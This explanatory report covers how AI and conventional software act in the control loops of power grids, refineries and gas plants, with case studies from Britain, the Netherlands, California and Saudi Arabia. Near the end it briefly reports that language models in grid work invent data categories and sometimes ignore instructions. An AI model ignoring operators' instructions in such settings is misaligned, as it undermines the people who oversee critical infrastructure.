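# AI in the Control Loops of Power Grids, Pipelines and Refineries: Operational Risk and Human Judgement

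## What is a control loop, and what changes when AI acts in one?

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a generator's throttle) adjusts the equipment. The sensor then measures the result. The target, such as a temperature or a power output, is called the setpoint. Power grids, pipelines, gas plants and refineries use many thousands of control loops. Engineers call the computers, controllers, sensors and networks that run these loops operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from office computing.

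Energy companies have used software around these loops for decades to forecast demand, watch for faults and suggest actions to operators. Some of that software now contains models that learned their behaviour from data, and some of it sends its output straight to equipment. These changes are separate, though people often confuse them. A learned model may only give operators advice, while a program without one may adjust power stations every few seconds.

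### One measurement in a power grid

All the conventional generators in an interconnected grid turn in step, so the whole network shares one frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when supply exceeds demand. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, explains how a control centre responds.

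Take a meter on a line that joins one operator's area to its neighbour's. The control centre's data system typically polls such points every two to six seconds, along with the frequency and the output of each generator. A program called automatic generation control (AGC) then works out how far the area is from balance. Leaving out small corrections, the formula for this area control error (ACE) is:

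ACE = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Flow out of the area counts as positive. B is the area's share of the duty to support frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and is negative by convention. In NERC's worked example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The flow term is −10 and the frequency term is −5. Subtracting the second from the first leaves an error of −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more. If the error needs correcting, AGC sends generators a "raise" signal or a new setpoint, without a person approving each signal. The generators' output then changes, and the meter registers the new flow on a later poll.

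The same telemetry feeds a slower process. Meters drift, fail and report at slightly different times, so a program called a state estimator calculates the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings, given the physics of the network. Other programs use that estimate to test what would happen if a line or generator failed. Economic dispatch then finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any line. In many markets it runs every five minutes. Operators watch the results, correct them and telephone power stations when something looks wrong.

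### One measurement in a refinery

In a refinery, the measurement might come from a temperature sensor at the outlet of the furnace that heats crude oil before distillation. Its signal goes to the distributed control system, the plant-wide network of controllers and operator screens. A basic controller there subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get an error, e, and computes a valve position from it, commonly as:

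output = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, to error that has persisted, and to error that is growing. The fuel valve moves, the furnace warms or cools, and the calculation runs again, typically within about a second.

One furnace affects everything downstream of it, so many refineries run advanced process control (APC) above the basic controllers. Engineers nudge each setpoint in turn, record how temperatures, pressures and product qualities respond, and fit a model to the results. Roughly once a minute, the APC software uses that model to predict how the unit will behave, searches for the series of setpoint changes that keeps everything within limits at the lowest cost, and sends the first of those changes to the basic controllers. It then takes new measurements and plans again.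 Operators can tighten the limits, or switch APC off and leave the basic controllers running alone.

So refineries had software that moved equipment without a person approving each move long before the present interest in AI. The boundary between APC and machine learning is not perfectly sharp, since engineers also fit the APC model to plant data. But the APC model is usually small and linear, and an engineer can inspect every relationship in it.

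### Who can act in time

When lightning strikes a transmission line, a protective relay in the substation detects the fault and opens the circuit breakers, usually within about a tenth of a second. When a large generator drops out, the spinning mass of the remaining machines gives up energy at once, and their governors begin to raise output within milliseconds to seconds. NERC compares a governor to cruise control in a car. How strongly a governor responds depends on a setting called droop. At the typical setting of 5 per cent, a 3-hertz drop in frequency would raise output by the generator's full capacity, so a 0.06-hertz drop raises it by about 2 per cent of capacity, or 10 megawatts for a 500-megawatt unit, if the unit has that much to spare.

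Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. AGC does that over roughly one to ten minutes, and operators rearrange reserves over the following minutes and hours. According to NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012), the fastest response comes from devices acting on local measurements, while the next comes from a control centre through manual or automated dispatch.

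A person has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a remedy and give an order, which takes minutes at best. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who watches the network at five-minute resolution and ideally sees the need for action a few hours ahead. Human approval is practical at that pace. It could just about work for advanced process control (APC), though nobody would keep up a decision a minute for a whole shift. A relay acts too fast for human approval, so any argument about keeping a person in the loop has to specify which loop it means.

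### Why protection stands apart

A refinery relies on safeguards separate from its ordinary controllers to prevent an explosion. If the furnace overheats, an alarm alerts the operator. If the temperature keeps rising, a safety instrumented system shuts off the fuel, using its own sensors, logic and valves. Relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. Engineers call these safeguards layers of protection, and their value depends on each layer failing independently of the others.

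Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary control fails dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the systems share a sensor, and one in ten control failures is a sensor fault that also stops the shutdown system from detecting the danger. Both then fail together about once in ninety years, even though neither system's own logic has got worse.

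A plant can tolerate a controller whose behaviour nobody can list in advance mainly because the shutdown system trips when the furnace gets too hot, whatever the cause. That reasoning fails if the learned model also supplies the shutdown system's readings or can change the temperature at which the system trips.

Grid relays similarly measure and act in the substation whether or not the control centre is working. But protecting equipment does not guarantee the supply of electricity. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, warn that congestion can set off cascading failures and end in a large-scale blackout. A bad control decision on a grid can therefore do widespread damage even when every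 relay works as designed.

### What "AI" refers to

The term "AI" covers programs with little in common. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and partners from five other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology. Its definitions are broad enough to include some safety instrumented systems and ladder logic, the simple rules that run many industrial controllers. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because the agencies judged that these raise more complex safety and security questions.

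Fixed logic follows rules that an engineer wrote down. For example, an under-frequency relay disconnects a preset block of customers when frequency falls to a preset value, and a technician can test every branch of the rule. Mathematical optimisation searches for the best answer to a stated problem. Economic dispatch, for instance, minimises the total cost of generation while matching supply to demand and keeping every line within its rating. Its answer can be wrong if the data or the stated limits are wrong, but anyone can check it against those limits.

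Supervised learning fits a model to past examples with known answers. Its standard use in energy is load forecasting. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that such models pick up nonlinear relationships between demand and weather, holidays and economic activity. Nobody programs these relationships by hand, and the model is not guaranteed to be accurate in conditions unlike the examples.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. The result is a policy that turns measurements directly into actions, so reinforcement learning is a more natural fit for control than forecasting is. The US national laboratory PNNL lists one example, HADREC, a deep-reinforcement-learning system for real-time emergency control of the grid. A typical task in emergency control is deciding how much demand to disconnect after a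 fault so that voltage recovers.

Language-model agents take a request in ordinary language, plan the steps and call other programs to carry them out. The danger is a fluent answer that violates the laws of physics. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose that the language model should only plan and explain, while a trusted solver does the arithmetic and users see only results that pass a separate check. They built an agent this way to diagnose and repair simulated cases in which the loss of equipment pushed a grid outside its limits. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3 per cent. An agent with that record would make a poor controller but may be quite useful as an engineer's assistant.

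*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) applies a similar idea to wildfire shutoffs, in which utilities cut power to some lines to avoid starting fires. Computing the best set of further lines to open can take too long, so a fine-tuned language model proposes a plan in a restricted format and existing grid software checks it.

Real systems mix these kinds. A learned forecast may feed an optimiser, and fixed logic may check the optimiser's output, so "AI runs the plant" could describe several different arrangements.

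The December 2025 guidance also sorts uses of AI by their level in the Purdue Model, a widely used scheme that groups industrial computers by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What is there | Uses of AI that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
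| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process, including distributed control systems and operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Workflow, security and analysis of exported plant data, including by language models and agents |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is detection, prediction or advice. The list comes close to a learned model acting on the process only at level 1. The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, working on data that has already left the plant, whereas both 2026 papers on language models would bring them much closer to live grid operations. A program's level is a poor guide to how much it can control, because site-wide software at level 3 can send setpoints to level 1 if someone has given it the connection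 and the permission.

### Five degrees of influence

A better guide is what has to happen between the software's output and a change in the equipment. Suppose a transmission line with a power station at each end can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. It is carrying 1,060, an overload it can stand for fifteen minutes. Because electricity also flows along parallel routes, each megawatt of generation moved from the sending end to the receiving end takes only 0.4 megawatts off the line. Removing the extra 60 megawatts therefore means moving 150.

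At the lowest degree, software analyses the event afterwards. It finds, say, that this line overloads on windy evenings when a particular power station is out for maintenance, and engineers change the operating plan. Several people have several days to catch a mistake in the analysis before it affects anything.

The next degree is live advice. While the line is overloaded, the software recommends moving 150 megawatts, and the operator decides whether to do so and gives the orders. GridOptions, a tool used in one transmission operator's control room, also gives advice, but it does so hours earlier, based on congestion forecast for the coming day. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it offers several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, so that operators can compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. The Texas grid operator ERCOT's white paper *Artificial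 Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of recommendations for faster and better-informed decisions.

Software can also prepare the action and wait for approval. It fills in the two orders, 150 megawatts down at one station and 150 up at the other, and the operator presses a button to approve them. The operator formally has as much authority as before, but accepting takes a second, while working out an alternative takes several of the fifteen minutes available.

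A veto reverses the default. The software gives two minutes' warning, then sends the orders unless the operator stops it. If the operator is on the telephone about another fault, the orders go out. The software treats silence as consent and cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one who has not looked.

At the highest degree of autonomy, the software acts within limits and without approval. It might be allowed to move up to 200 megawatts between named power stations, no faster than a set rate, but be required to hand the problem back to the operator if the line has not recovered after five minutes. The operator learns of the action from the screen. People used their judgement when they chose the limits, possibly months earlier.

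Live advice and prepared actions are both forms of advisory mode, in which a person must carry out or approve each action. Veto arrangements and action within limits are forms of closed-loop mode. Companies often test software first in shadow mode, where it runs on live data but its output is only recorded for comparison. This can show whether a recommendation looks sensible, but not fully what happens once the software acts, because its actions then change the measurements it receives next.

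AGC and APC have worked at the highest degree for decades. The new proposal is to use learned models there instead of a one-line formula or a model that an engineer can read.

### Where the scale comes from

The idea of grading automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. A person on the surface could not guide every movement of a distant mechanical arm, and no computer of the time could do the whole job alone. The study set out a ten-level scale. At the lowest level the human does everything, at the middle levels the computer acts if the human approves or does not object, and at the highest level the computer decides and acts without consulting the human.

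*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out that a single number for the level of automation leaves out too much. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. A control room may automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the last to a person. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use much the same stages to define three arrangements for critical infrastructure: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. They place GridOptions in the first arrangement.

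The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) summarises the alternative, which treats the two as separate dimensions, so that a design can be high on both. The objection has force here because an APC system with clear limits and a reliable off switch may leave an operator with more real control than a hundred manual loops would. The five degrees are still useful for the narrower question of what happens to the equipment if the operator does nothing.

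### When advice amounts to control

That answer can mislead in two ways. First, advice may reach equipment through another program. A power line can carry more in wind and cold air, and CSIS describes AI tools that raise or lower the line's rating as conditions change. Suppose such a model raises the limit in the example from 1,000 to 1,080 megawatts. The overload disappears from the screen, and automatic dispatch keeps loading the line. The model has determined what the power stations do without issuing an order. If nobody reviews the rating before dispatch uses it, the model is in the control loop, even if it is labelled advisory.

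Operators may also accept nearly everything the software proposes. Suppose it proposes a remedy for each of 1,000 overloads, 20 of the remedies are wrong, and operators reject 20. If they reject the wrong ones, approval has worked perfectly. If they reject 20 at random, they will probably catch none of the wrong ones, and the software is in effect running the line with a short delay. The acceptance rate is 98 per cent in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what operators did with the wrong proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, is a reason not to assume the better case.

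## How far has AI moved into the running of power grids?

Most AI in grid control rooms still gives advice. The system that comes closest to controlling equipment, the bulk dispatch function of Britain's Open Balancing Platform, contains no learned model. It uses conventional optimisation to choose batteries and small power stations, and an engineer must press a button before it dispatches them. In California, language-model agents help to review planned outages. Grid assistants trained by reinforcement learning remain largely in simulators.

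| System | What it computes | Method | Degree of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk dispatch, Great Britain | Instructions to many batteries and small power stations | Mathematical optimisation | Prepared action; an engineer approves it |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | Switching plans for the next day | Search and simulation | Advice; an operator chooses and gives the orders |
| Outage agents, California | Reports and warnings about planned outages | Language-model agents | Advice; a reviewer decides |
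| AI4REALNET assistants, Europe | Switching actions | Reinforcement and imitation learning | None yet; research in simulators |
| eGridGPT, United States | Guidance for control room staff | Fine-tuned language model | None yet; research demonstration |
| Intertrips, Great Britain | Whether to disconnect chosen generators after a fault | Fixed logic | Action within limits, without approval |

### Bulk dispatch in Britain

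NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, balances supply and demand partly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Generators and batteries name the prices at which they will raise or lower their output, and control room engineers accept the offers they need. Waqquas Bukhsh, the University of Strathclyde lecturer who wrote the bulk dispatch optimiser, told the trade magazine Utility Week (*Opening up balancing to batteries*) that instructing one unit by hand takes about 40 seconds. That was manageable when a few large power stations did most of the balancing. Instructing thirty batteries would take twenty minutes, so an engineer who needed power within fifteen had good reason to choose one gas plant instead.

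The Open Balancing Platform went live in December 2023. An engineer enters a requirement, such as 100 megawatts in 15 minutes. The optimiser takes into account each unit's price and physical limits, including how fast it can change output and how long it must stay at zero once it stops. It ranks the units from cheapest to most expensive, selects a set that meets the requirement under the market's rules, and generates an instruction for each one. The engineer checks the list, then either sends all the instructions together or removes some units and runs the optimiser again.

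Suppose the four cheapest offers come from batteries of 30, 40, 20 and 25 megawatts. To reach 100 megawatts, the optimiser takes the first three in full and 10 megawatts from the fourth. An engineer who knows that the 40-megawatt battery sits behind an overloaded line can remove it. The other three can supply only 75 megawatts, so the optimiser takes the missing 25 from the next cheapest offers.

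NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025), a set of slides for the industry, gives an example that took seven clicks, compared with 600 on the older systems. In March 2024, NESO added a faster version for batteries. It finds a solution in under ten seconds, so engineers can use it when frequency needs immediate correction.

None of this is machine learning. Bukhsh says the market's rules are coded into the optimiser, and he expected the operator to publish the program so that battery owners could reproduce its results. Britain's experience is therefore good evidence of how engineers work with prepared instructions, but much weaker evidence of how they would cope with a learned model, whose mistakes would be harder to trace.

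Even this transparent program had an early fault that the approval step did not stop. Soon after the launch, it accepted some very expensive offers from batteries. Paul Mason of the developer Harmony Energy said the volumes were small, and suspected that owners who did not want their batteries to run had set prices of £10,000 a megawatt-hour to put buyers off. The operator traced the fault to rare cases in which the optimiser changed a unit's output quickly just before or after the boundary between two trading periods. It stopped using the platform for batteries until it installed a fix on 8 January 2024. Utility Week does not explain why nobody rejected the offers, though one odd price is easy to miss in a long list.

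### What the fall in skip rates can show

Battery owners had long complained that engineers passed over their batteries for more expensive plants. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as the control room accepting an offer at a higher price than an alternative it could have used. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the average skip rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026.

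The optimiser probably deserves only part of the credit. It had already been choosing batteries for a year when the first of those periods began, so the figures do not compare dispatch with and without it. Pumped storage, which the original optimiser did not cover, improved almost as much, from 59 to 49 per cent. Several other things changed in between:

- During 2025 NESO gave engineers new screens that show when a line or group of lines will reach its limit, and made more of the units behind such limits available to the optimisers.
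- In October 2025 it added a way to pick units from a price list and instruct them in bulk without the optimiser.
- In November 2025 it improved how batteries report their availability.

In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, also attributes a fall in the overall skip rate, from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December, to the cumulative effect of many improvements.

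A lower skip rate is not always better, either. When a battery on the congested side of a transmission limit sells power that the grid cannot carry away, the control room pays it to stop. The battery still has its energy, so its operator tries to sell it again in the next trading period, and the control room has to pay again. An engineer who expects this may choose a more expensive action now because it will cost less over the evening. The method for counting skips often treats each five-minute period separately, so it records that choice as a skip.

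Dispatch volumes are better evidence that the platform changed engineers' behaviour. NESO reports that the daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 per cent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while the volume of energy rose by 425 per cent. The average instruction was therefore for little more than a third as much energy as before. Ben Guest, who manages a large battery fund, described a similar pattern to Utility Week soon after the launch, saying that batteries were getting far more trades, but tiny ones. Owners were also connecting new batteries throughout this period, so some of the growth would have happened without the platform.

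### Optimising behind a constraint

When a line is close to its limit, the cheapest battery may be in the wrong place, and engineers have had to allow for that themselves. NESO planned to have the optimiser do more of this work from April 2026, after delaying the release for further testing. Under the plan, the engineer enters how much the flow must change and selects the units that affect it. The optimiser then accounts for how prices and technical limits vary over time, and returns a set of instructions that the engineer can send with one click.

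The engineer would still make the final decision, but checking the list would be harder, because a list that makes sense over several hours may look wrong at any one moment, and vice versa. NESO has also not settled how to handle storage behind a constraint. The options in a consultation that ran until 26 November 2026 include using generators before batteries and limiting how many times a battery may charge and discharge during the congestion.

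A second program, the National Dispatch Optimiser, was due in December 2025. It calculates an output for every unit in the country every five minutes, and the platform adds these up into a target for each zone of the control room. NESO describes these targets as advice. But if engineers routinely enter them as their requirement for bulk dispatch, the output of one optimiser will become the input to another, and engineers will be checking both calculations in a single quick look.

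### Switching plans in the Netherlands

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses software when deciding how to connect the lines within its substations. The lines meet on heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler separates the lines into two groups and changes the routes power takes through the surrounding network. This can relieve an overloaded line without the operator having to pay a power station to change its output. But operators make little use of the method because the right arrangement for a given situation is hard to find, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

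TenneT built GridOptions to find such arrangements. Its first version covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the calculation, which starts from the forecast for the next day:

1. A simplified model of the grid estimates the flow on every line for every permitted arrangement of couplers, at each step of the day. It repeats the estimate with single pieces of equipment out of service, because the grid has to withstand the loss of any one of them. Engineers call this the N-1 standard.
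2. The program keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches.
3. It links these into plans for the whole day. A plan scores better if it lowers the load on the lines, switches rarely and leaves few couplers open. These aims conflict, so the program runs the search many times with different weights on each.
4. It picks 20 to 30 varied plans and tests them in the full simulator that TenneT uses for operations.

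The operator compares the plans in a table, chooses one or none, and arranges the switching.

TenneT first put a simpler version of GridOptions into the control room. Computing new plans every evening would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, for engineers to revise with the operators perhaps once a month, and each evening the software tested the list against the new forecast. These tests were physical simulations of plans that people had already examined, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues nonetheless call GridOptions the first AI-based decision tool in a transmission operator's control room.

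The paper reports that fairly simple switching plans can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent compared with no switching, an effect calculated on forecast flows. It does not give the number of days on which operators adopted a plan, or the amount TenneT saved on payments to power stations.

### What a list of plans can leave out

An operator who chooses from a list of options cannot see those the search missed. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search might miss on one very congested day in the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, a single failure would have pushed the most overloaded line to 144 per cent of its limit.

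The first method was an exact one, which covers every plan within set limits on switching and complexity. It found 83 distinct trade-offs that no other plan beat on all counts. Some of these plans removed all the overloads with only one layout change during the day. The second method was an evolutionary search, which starts with a population of plans and improves it by combining and altering them. Its best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs, and none of its plans removed the overloads.

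GridOptions may do better, because it uses another kind of search, which Groeneveld and colleagues did not test. Their exact method took under three minutes, but only after a large preliminary calculation of flows, and it treats the forecast as certain. A plan that passes in the simplified model may still cause voltage or stability problems.

Operators may also reject a plan that is correct on paper. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators a series of proposed layouts and asked whether they would switch to each one and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the software. That seems a sensible way to capture what operators know, although it will miss objections that arise only in situations they weren't shown.

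Developers are trying to shorten the calculation. TenneT accepted a wait of about an hour for plans made the evening before. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which uses data from two European grids, aims for less than 15 minutes from start to finish. At that speed, an operator could use a new plan on the same day but would have less time to study it.

### How operators have used GridOptions

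Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed any of them. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Their trust in AI tools, measured by questionnaire, was 69 out of 100, which the study rates as moderate.

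Three of the eight then did broader tasks and filled in standard questionnaires. They gave the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and reported a workload of zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three for doing especially well in the first round. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were easy.

So the operators can navigate the screens. The study did not compare their decisions with and without the tool, so it cannot show whether the tool improves them. It also gave the operators no bad plan to catch and no emergency to handle. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest that results might differ under stress.

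*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis by an outside observer (Koster, 2025), describes two half-shifts in one of TenneT's control rooms. GridOptions was still at an early stage, and operators weighed its plans against their own judgement. When an overload appeared that the forecast had not predicted, the senior operator isolated a pocket of the grid. This "quick and dirty" fix relieved the overload but temporarily put the system at greater risk. A long search through separate systems followed to find out why the forecast had been wrong.

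GridOptions works from forecasts, which arrived only every one to three hours at the time of the visit, and it cannot plan for an overload that the forecast misses. Koster also noticed that operators under pressure sometimes watched only the main display of line loadings. At those times, even a table of 30 good plans would have been little use to them.

### Outage reviews in California

Owners of generators and power lines must ask permission before taking them out of service for maintenance. The California Independent System Operator (ISO) reviews these requests for its own grid and, as reliability coordinator, for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are under way at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time.

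These numbers come from Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel where Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the ISO's work. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the ISO's AI system, and the article promotes that product.

The system divides the work among several agents. One reviews the next day's outage requests and writes a nightly report. It checks how each outage would affect the grid model and the market, compares it with past outages, searches the text for keywords and flags anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and still make the final decision.

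In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO staff say they tested each agent separately because AI systems can "hallucinate", or make things up, and they did not want to discover this only after assembling the whole system. According to Khuhro, the agents are now in production and process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night.

Eight minutes for 700 requests is less than a second each, while 40 hours of staff time comes to about three and a half minutes each. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the eight minutes don't include the time people spend reading the finished report. Khuhro does not say how much staff time the ISO now spends on reviews, how many harmless requests the agents flag, or how many dangerous ones they miss.

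Missed conflicts matter most because these decisions affect what operators can do the next day. Suppose a city needs at least two of its three supply lines on a hot afternoon, and two owners each ask to take out a different line that day. If the report fails to flag the conflict and the reviewer approves both requests, the real-time operators will have one line and few good options that afternoon.

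A reviewer could still catch the clash, but after several months of accurate reports might naturally spend less time on unflagged requests. Missing a problem because the software gave no warning is an omission error, and it would not show up in the record of approvals. To find such errors, the ISO would have to check a sample of unflagged requests independently or plant known clashes among them.

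### Assistants that learn to run a grid

GridOptions has to search for its plans, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training and can then suggest an action almost at once. That speed would help most in real-time operation, where operators have had little support in choosing actions. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators who mostly looked for solutions by hand and tested them in a simulator.

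The French transmission operator RTE encouraged research on the problem with a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs manage a simulated grid. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant tested on one of the competition grids. When the simulated grid becomes unsafe, a neural network identifies promising switching actions, and the program explores what each would lead to and produces a ranked list in under a second. An operator can test the candidates in a simulation before choosing one, so this system is also designed to advise operators in real time.

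A model that chooses a grid's layout is hard to train because the normal layout is adequate most of the time and few of the many alternatives improve on it. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* points out that models often learn to do nothing as a result. A high average score in a simulator may therefore come mostly from quiet hours and be a poor measure of how the model performs in the few hours when an operator needs help.

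The largest current effort in Europe is AI4REALNET, a research project with a budget of about €4 million that runs until March 2027. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. Its long-term aims include full control by AI, but its results so far come from simulators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetwORK operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, describes learning agents for power grids and programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks to test those agents. One agent trained by imitation outperformed others trained by reinforcement learning.

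The project has also worked on predicting when an agent is about to fail, which would let it hand over to a person in time. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, schedules the components to be integrated on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. That is a step towards realistic testing, but still some way from controlling French substations.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues summarise a similar proposal by Fan and colleagues, from work on dispatch in China. It combines AI, a detailed simulation of the grid and human dispatchers, and shifts tasks between them as conditions change. The proposal does not show that any control room works this way.

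### Language models in the control room

Apart from the Californian agents, language models for grid control are mostly at the demonstration stage. NREL's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* presents eGridGPT, a language model that the US laboratory adapted to run on a control room's own computers so that sensitive data can stay in the building. The abstract describes better forecasting and estimates of the grid's state as expected benefits, but reports no trial in a working control room.

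Some obstacles are basic. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of PNNL said that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. PNNL proposes giving the model well-organised data and, like Rojas and colleagues, leaving the calculations to conventional software. After recommending an action, the agent would run the usual check for what happens if another piece of equipment fails. This would catch an action that overloads a line, but it would not protect against the agent loading yesterday's data, because the check would use the same outdated data.

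### Where software already acts alone

Some software acts on the transmission grid without approval, but the established examples are conventional. They include automatic generation control (AGC) and the intertrip, a British scheme that disconnects selected generators when a particular line fails. Engineers arm the intertrip in advance. If the line then fails, the scheme disconnects the generators automatically, within 200 milliseconds in the version that NESO planned for East Anglia from July 2026. A similar scheme already operates on a boundary in Scotland.

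An intertrip lets the grid carry more power in normal conditions. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts. Without an intertrip, the control room has to hold the total flow to 1,000 megawatts, because either line might fail and leave the other carrying the full flow. If an intertrip can remove 400 megawatts of generation almost instantly, the lines can carry 1,400 megawatts between them. NESO expects the East Anglian scheme to save £170 million over its life by avoiding such precautionary cuts.

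But the grid now depends on the automation. If the intertrip fails to work when a line fails, the remaining line must carry 1,400 megawatts, and no operator can correct that within 200 milliseconds. Engineers can accept this arrangement because they can test the rule in advance, as with other fixed logic. To use a learned model instead, they would need comparable assurance about how it will behave, including after faults absent from its training data.

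## How far has AI moved into the control of refineries, gas plants and pipelines?

Process plants have given AI more direct control than transmission control rooms have. Learned models now adjust equipment without human approval at a Saudi gas plant, a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant, and refineries in Japan and Utah. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell or use these systems, and they publish more about savings than about faults. Pipeline companies have used software for decades to find leaks and plan pumping, though much of it relies on physics and statistics instead of machine learning.

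### Why plants moved first

A distillation column has a clear boundary. Engineers know which valves affect which temperatures, and a mistake usually shows up inside the column first, so software can control a few valves without running the rest of the plant. On a power grid, by contrast, a switching action can change the flow on lines across a whole region.

Plants also already had the connections a learned model needs, because advanced process control (APC) has written setpoints to basic controllers for decades. The model can use the same links, operator screens and off switch. A plant also usually has a safe state, since its safety instrumented system can shut a unit down with only some lost production. A grid has no equivalent, because shutting it down would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

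Conventional control had also left some jobs for operators to do by hand. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes experienced operators who have to halt automatic control and take over when, for instance, rain suddenly cools the equipment. Reinforcement learning was first used in plants for jobs like these.

Like the grid assistants that learn in simulators, a plant controller of this kind does most of its computing in advance (*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, 2024). It can also learn the simulator's errors, which are harder to find than a mistake in an APC model.

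"AI control" can refer to quite different connections:

| What the model produces | What happens next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A warning or suggestion | An operator decides what to do | TotalEnergies coker, Texas |
| A target or setpoint | APC or a basic controller works out the valve movement | Big West refinery, Utah |
| A valve position | The control system moves the valve, unless a fixed safety rule blocks it | ENEOS Materials, Japan |

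### Removing acid gas at Fadhili

Natural gas often comes out of the ground mixed with carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrodes steel. To remove these "acid gases", a plant sends the natural gas up a tall column while a solution of amine, a chemical that binds to both, runs down through it. Clean gas leaves at the top. The loaded amine flows to a second column, where steam heats it until it releases the acid gases, and pumps return the amine to the first column.

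Operators can make the gas cleaner by pumping more amine and heating it harder, but both use energy. Suppose a customer accepts up to four parts per million of hydrogen sulphide. Amine absorbs less when it is warm, so an operator who expects a hot afternoon may aim for one part per million to be safe. A controller that continually adjusts to the temperature can keep the gas closer to four, using less amine and steam.

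Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its reinforcement-learning agents control the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant directly and autonomously. The company first trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated their reliability. It then linked them to CENTUM VP, its distributed control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. It introduced the agents in three phases, extending their control across sections of the unit until it included the core process. Yokogawa does not name the sections or say how long each phase lasted.

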